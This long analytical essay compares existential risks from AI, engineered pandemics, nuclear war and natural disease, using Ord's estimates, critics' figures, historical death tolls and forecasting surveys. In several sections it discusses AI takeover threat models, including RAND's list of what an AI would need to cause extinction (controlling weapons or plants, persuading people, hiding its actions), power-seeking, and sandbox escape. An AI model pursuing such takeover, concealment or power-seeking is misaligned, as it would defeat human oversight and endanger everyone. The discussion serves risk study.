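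The same commentary points out that Ord never defines "unaligned AI" exactly. He mostly discusses a system that seizes control for itself, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow transfer of power to machines. It is unclear whether the 1 in 10 includes them. The figure does cover catastrophes that people survive, so his estimate for extinction by AI must be lower.

The table's figure for nuclear war also understates the danger of war as a whole. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said that wars between great powers account for more than one percentage point of existential risk over the century. This is over ten times his figure for nuclear war, but still far below his figure for AI.

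### How Ord reached the figures

Ord's estimate for natural pandemics has the most evidence behind it. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 1% chance of wiping out the species each century, its chance of lasting this long would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. The natural risk must therefore be much lower than 1%. Ord thinks the risk is roughly the same today, because modern medicine offsets the effect of modern travel, which helps diseases spread.

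Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times higher than for natural ones because someone may be trying to cause them. Natural selection favours viruses that spread, and killing the host often doesn't help them do so. A weapons programme or a murderous cult could deliberately try to kill people. Ord thinks accidents in well-meaning research contribute much less to the risk, because such research makes pathogens somewhat worse, not thousands of times worse.

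His estimate for nuclear war was low because scientists know of no way an all-out war with today's arsenals would kill everyone, and he had found no convincing account of how it would end civilisation permanently.

Ord got the AI figure by multiplying a 50% chance that people would build something more intelligent than humanity within the century by a 20% chance that, if they did, they would lose control of the future (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1). *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI*, an online discussion, quotes his explanation that the 50% started from the overall view of AI experts. The 20% is his own judgement. AI is therefore at the top of the table because of a number that nobody can check against a historical record. Natural pandemics are at the bottom partly because such a record exists for them.

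### What has changed since 2020

In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord reassessed the four best-known dangers. He thought climate risk had fallen, because emissions were well below the worst projections and extreme warming looked less likely. He thought nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026, and the foundation that supplied about 45% of the funding for nuclear arms control work had withdrawn. If the arsenals grow, his reason for a low estimate of nuclear risk becomes weaker.

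He found the picture for pandemics mixed. Covid exposed weaknesses in the institutions that were supposed to manage it, and governments then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. But scientists produced several vaccines within a year, when most experts had expected the first to take at least two years. Language models, however, may help more people learn to make dangerous pathogens.

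The biggest change in AI since Ord wrote the book was in the kind of system at the frontier. The leading systems then were game-playing agents such as AlphaGo, which learned to beat an opponent whatever the opponent did. Nothing in their training covered human values, and nobody knew how to teach them those values. Language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing, much of it about how people treat each other and how others judge that treatment, so the remaining problem is to make human values guide what the models do. They also don't have to be agents. Ord suggested that because they learn from human text, their abilities might level off near those of the best humans. He weighed this against a new race between some of the world's largest companies. He gave no new figures and said that none of the old ones had changed much.

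Two of those reassurances now look weaker. Companies have turned language models into agents, and AI has disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a famous geometry problem that human experts had failed to settle. In July 2026, Ord told Wiblin that his median date for AI capable of taking over the world was 2038. He doubted that self-improving AI would cause a sudden explosion in ability, but he couldn't rule it out, and he wanted a moratorium on superintelligence.

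That date affects the estimate in *The Precipice*. If there is a 50% chance of such AI by 2038, the chance over the whole century must be higher. If it were 90%, and the chance of losing control were still 20%, the combined risk would be 18%. But the chance of losing control may have changed too, since it depends on how well people have prepared by the time such AI arrives.

### Survivors and adversaries

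Even a terrible pandemic would probably leave many people alive. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would spare about 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population. The last survivors would also be the hardest people to reach, such as islanders who had closed their harbours or sailors who had stayed at sea. A virus can evolve, but neither it nor nuclear fallout can notice that an island has closed its harbour and look for another way in.

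The main reason for thinking that AI might kill everyone, while a pandemic or a nuclear war would leave survivors, is that an intelligent adversary could adapt. If its first attack failed, it could find out why and try something else, and it could prepare for the defences people were likely to use. This argument applies much less to smaller disasters. A pandemic could kill a tenth of humanity without any strategy, so someone can accept the argument and still think disease is more likely to cause a global catastrophe.

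War already involves intelligent adversaries, so adaptability alone doesn't make AI more dangerous than war. But a government needs soldiers, who may refuse orders, and it usually wants people left to rule if it wins. Its own citizens would also die in a war that killed everyone. An AI might have no such stake in human survival, at least once it could keep its own power stations and chip factories running. Until then it would need people, so killing them would be self-defeating.

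A terrorist group that wanted to kill everyone would be more like the AI case, which is partly why Ord ranks engineered pandemics second, after AI. But such groups have far fewer resources than a state, and their members are as vulnerable to disease as anyone else.

### What happened to other species

Ord's argument for the 20% begins with the fact that people decide what happens to other animals, such as orangutans and blackbirds. Orangutans are stronger than people, so he attributes this control to human intelligence and the ability to communicate, learn and work in teams across generations. If people build something that surpasses them in these abilities, they lose the advantage that gave them control.

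James Fodor, a critic of *The Precipice*, objects that intelligence only partly explains human power. Human brains have hardly changed in 10,000 years, yet that power has grown enormously because people co-operate on a larger scale and build on what earlier generations learned. He also disputes Ord's use of Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan as examples of people who gained vast power with ordinary human intelligence. None of them was the greatest mind of his time. They took over or united existing groups by winning loyalty and inspiring fear, which Fodor thinks would be hard for a machine without a body.

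This is a fair correction to the word "intelligence", and it resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's point that human power comes largely from tools and knowledge. But it doesn't show that AI would lack the other abilities. An AI system can learn from the same libraries people use, and thousands of copies can work together without winning one another's loyalty. The doubt about bodies also looks weak now that Hackenburg and colleagues have found AI more persuasive than professionals. If organisation or charm turns out to be the decisive ability, the question is whether machines will surpass people at it.

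The comparison with animals has other weaknesses. Apes did not design humans or test early versions of them in a sandbox, as people can with AI. A large gap in intelligence also doesn't always lead to extinction. Rats have survived centuries of human efforts to get rid of them, and other animals that reproduce quickly and can live almost anywhere have done well beside humans. People are similarly adaptable in where they can live. The comparison is more convincing as a warning that humans could lose control. Gorillas are still alive, but people decide how much forest they have. If humanity were in that position, it would have suffered an existential catastrophe without dying out.

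### Why a machine would oppose people

None of this makes AI dangerous unless its goals conflict with human ones. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, stress that an AI wouldn't need to hate anyone to be dangerous. They quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam. An AI seeking land or energy for some other purpose could treat people the same way.

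Proponents add a political reason to expect power-seeking AI to the usual argument that power helps with almost any goal. Governments will want AI that serves their own interests, and those that don't seek power will tend to lose influence to those that do. Competition could therefore select for power-seeking machines even if nobody made a mistake in programming them. This resembles an old theory that states seek power mainly because being weaker than their neighbours is unsafe. Like that theory, it explains a tendency and allows for exceptions, since states also form alliances and keep treaties.

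Yudkowsky and Soares make the most confident case. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone. Engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI until it does well in training, rather than writing its goals directly, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. Evolution gave humans a taste for sweetness because sugar supplied energy, and humans then invented sweeteners without calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's goals to be as far from its training as those sweeteners are from early humans' nutritional needs, and very few such goals would be best served by keeping people alive.

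The argument's proponents are more confident than its uncertainty justifies. They can't be sure that an AI's goals will be fatal if nobody can tell what goals training will produce. Language models also learn from human writing, so their goals may not be a random draw from all possible goals. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI is a large existential risk or that it is no risk at all.

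Soares and Yudkowsky's institute is less absolute in its policy work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the likelihood of extinction on the present course as "unacceptably high" and recommends that governments build the ability to halt dangerous AI work. Hubinger's point that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is narrower still. It is evidence of poor preparation, which is a good reason for alarm if superintelligence is close. But it doesn't by itself justify his figure of more than 10%, because Anthropic might develop a plan in time or superintelligence might be easier to align than he fears.

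A person can rank AI first without sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence. Suppose someone accepts Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and gives superhuman AI an 80% chance of arriving this century. They would rank AI higher if they thought the chance of then losing control permanently was more than about 4%, because 0.8 × 0.042 is about 1 in 30. Even if they were 95% sure that people would keep control, they would rank AI above pandemics.

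### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In a RAND study, Michael Vermeer and his colleagues asked whether AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside what it would want. Vermeer described the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because they expected humans to be too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this by working through three existing dangers that an AI might exploit, and counted the AI as successful only if every human died.

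The world has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, but the team calculated that even if an AI launched them all, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

The team considered pathogens and changes to the climate plausible threats. It thought an AI could probably cause a pandemic with almost total lethality and worldwide reach, but would still have to deal with communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary carbon emissions wouldn't make the whole planet uninhabitable, but enough of the far more powerful greenhouse gases that industry can produce would. An AI would have to organise that production without international monitors stopping it.

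The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- an objective of killing everyone
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without human support after society began to collapse

Vermeer thinks someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident, although the extinction itself could not be accidental. He opposes shutting down AI development, because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most dangerous greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety.

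The results match part of Ord's ranking, because they place deliberately caused pandemics above nuclear war as a route to extinction. They also weaken the claim that an AI catastrophe is impossible to describe. The original hypothesis still holds mainly because it includes the word "conclusively". The team found two routes that might work and listed obstacles, but didn't estimate how likely an AI was to overcome them.

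The first item on the list may also be too strict. The engineer in Hawking's example floods the anthill without aiming to kill ants. An AI that covered the land with power stations, or changed the atmosphere to suit its machines, might kill everyone as a side effect. The AI would still need the other three abilities, or something close to them.

### Killing everyone or taking control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that a conqueror rarely needs to kill a whole population. In 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. Once an AI had control, the group argued, it could cause extinction later by any method and at any speed. The group also saw no reason why a future AI would limit itself to the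 three dangers RAND examined.

The distinction between killing and control matters because permanent loss of control is itself an existential catastrophe. But the bombing of Rotterdam worked because a German army was already in the country and could occupy it afterwards. An AI would need some equivalent, either machines or people willing to obey it. The occupation ended after five years, when foreign armies defeated Germany. No outside force would rescue humanity as a whole, so an AI might keep control for longer than any human conqueror, but the example doesn't show how it would gain control.

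In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that each of these outcomes needs its own explanation. An account of extinction has to show how a failure would start and spread, why people couldn't stop it, and why nobody would survive or recover. Evidence for one step doesn't establish the rest. For instance, a system's escape from a sandbox is evidence about containment, but not about whether isolated communities could survive. Permanent loss of control might involve no disaster, as in the gradual handover that Tegmark describes.

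Experts still disagree about whether anyone has described a realistic path to extinction. In September 2026, Business Today reported that writers at MIT Technology Review were split. One saw no realistic path based on what AI can do now. Another was more cautious because AI's progress had already made plausible some developments that people once dismissed as speculation. The two views are compatible. Ord and Hubinger also place most of the danger in future systems, so the lack of a path for today's AI is weak evidence against their view, though it does count against anyone who expects extinction from current models.

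The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, nobody can conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They are right, but many things that never existed are also hard to imagine. Because a superintelligence is so hard to imagine, there is reason to distrust both high and very low estimates of the risk.

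### Are Ord's figures too high?

Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, examined everything Ord wrote in support of his two pandemic figures and found very little argument for either. Ord lists cases of pathogens escaping from laboratories and concludes that even the most secure laboratories aren't safe enough for research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic as bad as the 1918 influenza. But a pandemic on that scale would not be an existential catastrophe. The worst outcome modelled in a thousand-page report on such research for the American government was 80 million deaths, about 1% of humanity.

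Thorstad also thinks that Ord leaves out reassuring details. Ord says that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed 9,000 scientists, but omits a leading expert's view that it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord presents the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as wanting to destroy humanity, which Thorstad says is false. Ord also asks what will happen when such groups can cause a pandemic, without arguing that biotechnology will soon let them cause one that ends civilisation.

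Some of Thorstad's comparisons are weak. He doubts that 10,000 repetitions of Covid would produce a single existential catastrophe, and uses this against the figure for natural pandemics. An early reply to his essay pointed out that the relevant test is 10,000 different pandemics, some of them far deadlier than Covid. It also noted that amateur biology in 2085 may be much more dangerous than it was in 2023, and that nobody could have direct evidence of that yet. These points show that the risk could be higher than past experience suggests, but they don't supply the missing argument for the 1 in 30 estimate.

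Fodor tried to supply his own figures. To cause extinction, he argued, a pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people, whereas the deadliest disease that spreads easily between humans kills about 90%. Its makers would probably need to test it on many people without anyone noticing. Public health measures would then have to fail in every major country, along with every attempt at a treatment or vaccine. He made a similar list for AI and multiplied the probabilities.

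| Engineered pandemic | Fodor's estimate | AI | Fodor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suitable pathogen is possible | 1% | AI outperforms people at nearly everything | 50% |
| Someone could make it this century | 10% | It gains the power to take over | 10% |
| Someone makes and releases it | 20% | It has a reason to take over | 10% |
| Public health measures fail | 10% | It kills everyone or keeps control permanently | 10% |
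| Medical measures fail | 10% | | |
| **Total** | **1 in 500,000** | **Total** | **1 in 2,000** |

Both totals are lower than Ord's, by a factor of about 17,000 for pandemics and 200 for AI. Like Carlsmith's calculation, they are very sensitive to the probability given to each step. One reply to Fodor used the same steps for AI with different probabilities and got about 1%. When the writer allowed for many AI systems acting together, instead of one taking over alone, the result was about 8%. The replies also questioned Fodor's last step, that an AI's goals might change over time and lead it to give up control, because a machine hostile enough to subjugate people seems unlikely to become generous later.

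Fodor wrote as a sceptic and warned readers not to take his numbers very seriously, yet they make AI 250 times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, compared with three times in Ord's table. Part of the gap comes from his definitions, because his pandemic figure covers only extinction while his AI figure also includes permanent control. Part comes from his estimate of a 1% chance that a suitable pathogen exists, but raising that to 10% would still leave AI 25 times as dangerous. Applying Thorstad's criticism to pandemics alone would also increase the relative danger of AI, because it would lower the figure for pandemics. To reverse Ord's ranking, a critic has to show that he exaggerated the danger from AI more than the danger from disease.

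## What the record of disease and violence says about future catastrophe

Disease and violence have killed people in every century, so researchers can use past death tolls as a starting point for estimating future risk. Ord's and Fodor's figures for AI are personal judgements, because no AI catastrophe has happened.

### Deaths in an ordinary year

Infectious diseases caused about 14% of the world's 60 million deaths in 2023, or roughly 8.4 million, according to Our World in Data's *Causes of Death*. The biggest killers were lower respiratory infections such as pneumonia. The World Health Organization's *The top 10 causes of death* (2026) attributes 2.7 million deaths to these infections and 0.9 million to COVID-19. Malaria, HIV and tuberculosis together killed about 2.47 million people in 2024, according to CIDRAP's *Fragile progress on global public health under threat*.

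Violence kills far fewer people than disease. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* puts the world's homicide rate in 2024 at 5.1 per 100,000 people, which comes to about 415,000 victims. That is typical of recent decades. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated 458,000 victims in 2021 and between 400,000 and 450,000 in most years.

Wars and other organised violence killed around 244,600 people in 2025, up from 187,000 in 2024, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for 94,700 of these deaths. These counts are rough. Uppsala found that deaths from deliberate attacks on civilians more than quadrupled in 2025, largely because of massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher, while the UN's human rights office reported a 23% fall in civilian deaths. The UN office counts only deaths it can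 document, in 20 of the deadliest conflicts.

Infectious disease kills nearly 13 times as many people as homicide and armed conflict combined. Together, the three kill about 0.1% of humanity each year, or 0.5% in five years. A global catastrophe would have to kill about 20 times as many people over those five years, so death rates in ordinary years are a poor guide to how often one might happen.

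### The worst disasters on record

| Event | Deaths | World population at the time | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1353 | 25–50 million in Europe alone | 390 million | 6–13% |
| First World War | 15 million | 1.8 billion | 0.9% |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 30 million | 1.8 billion | 1.7% |
| Second World War | 73 million | 2.3 billion | 3.2% |
| COVID-19, 2020–2023 | 22 million | 7.8 billion | 0.3% |

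The figures for wars and earlier populations come from Cirillo and Taleb's *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015). The influenza toll is from Gavi's *New study suggests risk of extreme pandemics like COVID-19 could increase threefold*. Some historians put it as high as 100 million, which would still be under 6% of the world's population at the time. The COVID-19 toll is the estimate of excess deaths (deaths above the number expected without the pandemic) in WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026*. Governments reported only 7 million COVID-19 deaths.

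Only the Black Death may have passed the 10% threshold, which would have required about 39 million deaths within five years. Deaths in the Middle East and North Africa would add to the European toll, but the epidemic lasted about seven years, and medieval records are too poor to show whether it passed the threshold.

No war clearly passed that threshold. The wars around China's Three Kingdoms period killed about 19% of the world's population, the largest share in Cirillo and Taleb's data, but over many decades. The An Lushan rebellion, which began in China in 755 and lasted eight years, may have killed 13 million people, or 5% of humanity. The highest estimate is 36 million, or 15%. But historians long inferred the toll from a sharp drop in the tax census, and the count may have fallen because fewer officials were left to carry it out. The true toll could be a tenth of the usual estimate.

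One disease in 2,000 years is too few to give a useful rate.

### Estimating the frequency of rare disasters

When the largest events are too rare to count, researchers measure how quickly smaller events become rarer as they get bigger, then extend the pattern. The resulting estimate depends on the tail of the distribution, which describes how likely extreme values are. Human height has a thin tail, so nobody is three times as tall as the average person, but war deaths have a heavy tail, and one war can kill more people than hundreds of others combined.

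Cirillo and Taleb collected 565 conflicts since AD 1 that killed more than 3,000 people each. They fitted a curve to the 331 that killed more than 25,000:

P(*X* > *x*, given *X* > *u*) = (1 + ξ(*x* − *u*)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here *X* is the number of deaths in a war, *u* is the threshold of 25,000, σ sets the scale (about 90,600 deaths) and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. They estimated ξ at about 1.5. With those values, a war that passes the threshold has a 5.2% chance of killing more than 5 million people and a 1.1% chance of killing more than 50 million. A death toll ten times as high is therefore less than five times as rare.

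The curve implies a war with over 5 million deaths about every 116 years, reasonably close to the actual average gap of 93 years. Extending it to 720 million deaths, a tenth of the world's population in 2015, gives one such war about every 3,200 years. But that death toll is almost ten times that of the deadliest war in the data, so the estimate assumes the curve keeps its shape well beyond the data.

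In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) used a similar method on four centuries of epidemics. They measured each epidemic's intensity, the share of the world's population it killed per year, and found another heavy tail. They also found that the rate of new epidemics had varied widely. In a conference abstract on the same work, they estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza had ranged from 0.27% to 1.75% since 1600. At those rates, the chance of at least one such epidemic during a 75-year life would be between 18% and 73%.

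Gavi reported researchers' estimates that a pandemic like COVID-19 has about a 2% chance of occurring in any year and a 38% chance in a lifetime. These figures are inconsistent over a full lifetime, since a constant 2% a year gives a 38% chance after 24 years and 78% after 75. The researchers also expected the risk to rise, possibly doubling in the coming decades, as environmental change exposes people to more animal diseases.

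The boldest extrapolation from the epidemic data was that a pandemic killing most of humanity would occur, on average, at least once every 12,000 years, even if a vaccine or treatment were ready within a year. At that rate, there would have been about 17 such pandemics in the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. Small groups of hunter-gatherers were too scattered for most epidemics to reach them all, so this doesn't refute the estimate, but it does show how much the estimate depends on modern conditions. The worst epidemic in the data killed less than 2% of humanity, and the data begin too late to include the Black Death.

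### Has war declined?

Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over the centuries, and that the decades since 1945 have been unusually free of wars between great powers. If war is becoming rarer, estimates based on the past would overstate its future danger. Cirillo and Taleb replied that the period since 1945 was too short to show that war is becoming rarer.

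Cirillo and Taleb counted about sixty years without a war that killed more than 5 million people, which is weak evidence that the risk has fallen. If wars begin at random and the risk never changes, the chance of having none for *t* years is e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the average gap between them. With an average gap of 93 years, the chance of sixty years without such a war is 52% if the risk is unchanged and 72% if it has halved. Someone who first thought these two possibilities equally likely should end up only 58% confident that the risk had halved. It would take about 280 years without such a war for the chance of a gap that long, at unchanged risk, to fall to 5%. Wars that kill over 50 million people have come about every 345 years, so the eight decades since 1945 are even weaker evidence that the risk of those wars has fallen.

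A heavy tail also makes averages misleading. Most of the expected deaths come from a few enormous wars, so an average taken over a period without one leaves out most of the danger. Cirillo and Taleb calculated the average toll implied by their fitted curve, capping the deaths from any war at the world's population. For conflicts that would kill at least 145,000 people in a world of 7.2 billion, the average was 18 million deaths in the data and 37 million under the curve.

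The two sides also disagree about how to measure a war. Pinker compares deaths with the world's population at the time, which makes older wars look larger. Cirillo and Taleb quote Robert Epstein, who asked why anyone should be content with "only a relative decrease". The relative measure matters because a person's chance of dying in a war depends on the share of the population killed. It also helps Pinker's case, because the average gap between wars equivalent to 5 million deaths today falls to 35 years, and sixty years without one would have only an 18% chance of happening by luck. But some estimates of the Vietnam War's toll are high enough to pass the scaled threshold. If that war counts, only 40 years had passed without such a war when Cirillo and Taleb were writing, which has a 32% chance of happening by luck.

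In 2012, Pinker answered an earlier version of Taleb's criticism by saying that he had described the past and hadn't promised that peace would last. The two sides therefore disagree less than their tone suggests. In 2015, Cirillo and Taleb accepted that wars had probably become fewer and smaller in the 50 years after the Second World War, and wrote that the data neither supported nor contradicted a lasting change. Taleb went further in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), writing that the risk of violent conflict "has not been decreasing". Cirillo and Taleb's data on the waiting times between wars can't establish that either. Pinker could still be right, because trade, nuclear deterrence or changing attitudes to war may have reduced the risk, but he would have to show that those causes are working and will continue.

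Recent wars don't settle the dispute. Uppsala's researchers recorded 65 conflicts involving states in 2025, including eight between states, both the highest numbers since their data begin in 1946. But conflict deaths that year were about 0.003% of the world's population, whereas the Second World War killed about 0.5% in an average year. We can learn little more about the chance of a huge war from a year with many smaller conflicts than from a year with few.

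### Events that have never happened

Fitting a curve requires a record of smaller events of various sizes. No such record exists for an AI takeover, so the simplest approach is to ask what we can learn from the fact that one hasn't happened.

The rule of succession, a formula from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance that an event will happen in the next trial. If the event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, and every probability from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before the trials, the estimate is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If it has never happened, the estimate is 1/(*n* + 2), which shrinks as the trials accumulate but never reaches zero.

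The difficulty is deciding what counts as a trial. Statisticians call the set of comparable cases the reference class, and different reference classes lead to very different estimates.

| Reference class | Record | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Years since AI research began in 1956 | No AI catastrophe in 70 years | 1.4% for next year |
| Years since the release of ChatGPT | No AI catastrophe in 4 years | 17% for next year |
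| Centuries of human existence | No extinction in 2,000 centuries | 0.05% for the next century |
| An imagined list of 25 major technologies | None caused a global catastrophe | 3.7% for AI |
| Four other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* spread | All four disappeared | 83% for a species that meets a more capable rival |

None of these estimates deserves much trust. The last one depends on the assumption that modern humans caused all four disappearances, which scientists dispute, and some Neanderthals had children with modern humans. The first counts 1956 as a trial, although no computer of that time was capable of a takeover. If only machines more capable than people could cause the catastrophe, there have been no trials yet. The rule then gives ½, which comes entirely from the starting assumption that every probability was equally likely.

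Pinker and Mueller therefore can't take much reassurance from the fact that no AI catastrophe has happened yet, but people who fear AI can't use Laplace's rule to support a high estimate either. The rule puts the chance of at least one event by 2100 at *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1), where *n* is the number of years so far without one and *m* is the 74 years remaining. Counting from 1956, that is 51%, but the rule would give the same figure for any other imagined disaster that hadn't happened since then.

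Nuclear war has the same problem. The United States and the Soviet Union have both had nuclear weapons since 1949, and no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war in the 77 years since. The rule gives a 1.3% chance of one next year and a 49% chance of one by 2100. But the years weren't equally dangerous. The Cuban missile crisis brought the two countries much closer to war in 1962 than anything did in 1995. The record can rule out some high estimates, since a 4% risk every year would have left less than a 5% chance of getting through 77 years without a nuclear war. But it can't distinguish a yearly risk of 1% from one of 0.01%, and it contains no information about how many people would die.

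For engineered pandemics, even the number of past events is uncertain. Scientists first combined DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, and nobody is known to have caused a pandemic with a designed pathogen since then. But many researchers think the 1977 influenza pandemic came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, and the origin of COVID-19 is disputed. The number of pandemics that research may have caused could therefore be counted as zero, one or two. None of those totals would help much in estimating what a future attacker could do with better tools. The record of natural epidemics is no substitute, because nobody designed those diseases to kill.

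The comparative argument is therefore strongest for natural pandemics and conventional war. Both have caused disasters of many sizes, and a disease may already have killed a tenth of humanity. But forecasters have to rely on judgement, much as they do for AI, when they assess the dangers that Ord ranks just below AI or those that people most fear in a modern war.

### Expected deaths

Even without a reliable probability, we can calculate how likely an AI catastrophe would have to be for its expected death toll to match that of dangers already killing people. If a catastrophe has probability *p* by 2100 and would kill *N* people, the expected deaths per year are *p* × *N* ÷ 74. A catastrophe at the 10% threshold would kill 820 million of the world's 8.2 billion people.

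| Cause | Deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Infectious disease, 2023 | 8.4 million |
| Homicide, 2024 | 415,000 |
| Armed conflict, 2025 | 244,600 |
| Catastrophe killing 820 million, 2% chance by 2100 | 220,000 expected |
| Catastrophe killing 820 million, 10% chance by 2100 | 1.1 million expected |
| Extinction, 1% chance by 2100 | 1.1 million expected |

If the catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening by 2100, it causes slightly fewer expected deaths a year than armed conflict caused in 2025. At 10%, it causes more than homicide and armed conflict combined, but only about an eighth as many as infectious disease. For expected deaths to match those from infectious disease, the chance of a catastrophe of that size by 2100 would have to be 76%, while the chance of extinction would have to be only 7.6%.

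Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within ten years is far higher than that. It works out to 82 million expected deaths a year, more than the 61 million people who died of all causes in 2023. Anyone who accepts it has to rank AI above disease and violence on expected deaths alone, even without considering the distant future.

The table understates expected deaths from disease and war because it includes possible catastrophes only for AI. An epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would kill about 140 million people today. At the yearly probabilities that Marani and colleagues estimated, such epidemics add between 370,000 and 2.4 million expected deaths a year. In Cirillo and Taleb's scaled data, wars equivalent to at least 50 million deaths today occurred about every 104 years, which adds at least 480,000 expected deaths a year. Even if only these catastrophes are counted,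 disease and war could each still rank above AI in the 2% case. In the other two cases, AI would rank above war on that minimum figure, and whether it ranked above pandemics would depend on which end of the range was right.

Death tolls also don't measure how preventable the deaths are. Doctors already know how to prevent many deaths from diarrhoea and malaria, whereas no one can be sure which AI research would prevent a catastrophe. A donor with a limited budget might therefore fund malaria nets even if AI had the higher expected death toll. But if hardly anyone else were funding AI safety, the donor might choose it even if AI's expected toll were lower.

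### Counting future generations

In the table, a 1% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the smaller catastrophe have the same expected number of deaths. Extinction has the larger expected loss if people who would have been born later also count. If humanity would otherwise survive for another 10,000 years, with 8.2 billion people alive at any time and an average lifespan of 80 years, about a trillion people would still be born. A 1% chance of losing them adds about 139 million lives a year to the expected loss from extinction. The expected loss from the smaller catastrophe stays at 1.1 million lives a year if the population recovers.

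A 1% chance of extinction would then outweigh infectious disease by more than 16 to 1, and even a chance of one in 1,700 would match it. The same reasoning applies to any extinction risk, so whichever is most likely to end humanity ranks first. By Ord's estimates that is AI, but someone who thought an engineered virus more likely to kill everyone would rank the virus first. The diseases that kill the most people today would rank at the bottom, because they have almost no chance of ending humanity.

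The result depends heavily on the invented 10,000 years. Assuming a million years instead would make it a hundred times larger, and assuming 100 years, a hundred times smaller. High estimates of risk also shorten the future at stake, since humanity could expect to last only about 600 years if Ord's total of one in six recurred every century. Anyone who claims both that the danger is high now and that an immense future depends on avoiding it has to believe that the danger will later fall and stay low.

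Some philosophers reject the calculation for a different reason. They argue that an act can wrong only people who exist or will exist, so nobody suffers a loss by never being born. On that view, extinction is terrible because it kills 8.2 billion people, and there is no need to add people who would never be born to the figures in the table.

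## How forecasters, AI experts and the public rank the risks

Researchers can't calculate a reliable probability of an AI takeover or an engineered pandemic from the historical record, so they have asked people for their judgement. The most ambitious attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two on matters such as foreign elections and the price of gold. The other 80 were experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. The institute planned to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' judgement and arrive at numbers both groups could accept, but after four months of discussion their estimates were still far apart.

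### The 2022 tournament

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the procedure in a podcast interview, *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). It had four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed their forecasts in teams with other superforecasters, and experts did the same with other experts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other.
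4. Each merged team read the forecasts of other teams.

Participants could change their numbers at every stage, and they wrote about five million words explaining them.

Paying people for accuracy was difficult because forecasts for 2100 could not be checked for decades, and no one would be alive to collect a prize for predicting extinction. For questions that ran past 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted the answers of the other superforecasters and experts and scored higher the closer they came. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes some evidence that people who are good at this also make better short-range forecasts. Participants with high scores gave lower estimates of risk. But the superforecasters' advantage in scoring came from predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time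 discussing forecasts together.

The organisers kept the deadliest pathogens out of the team discussions because written arguments about how to make one might have helped somebody do it. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risk, says they asked about these pathogens only in questionnaires before and after the tournament. Just seven biorisk experts completed the last questionnaire.

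The table gives each group's median estimate for 2100. Extinction here includes a fall in the human population to fewer than 5,000. The experts' figures for engineered pathogens come from a blog summary, Wash Park Prophet's *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023).

| Danger | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
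|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
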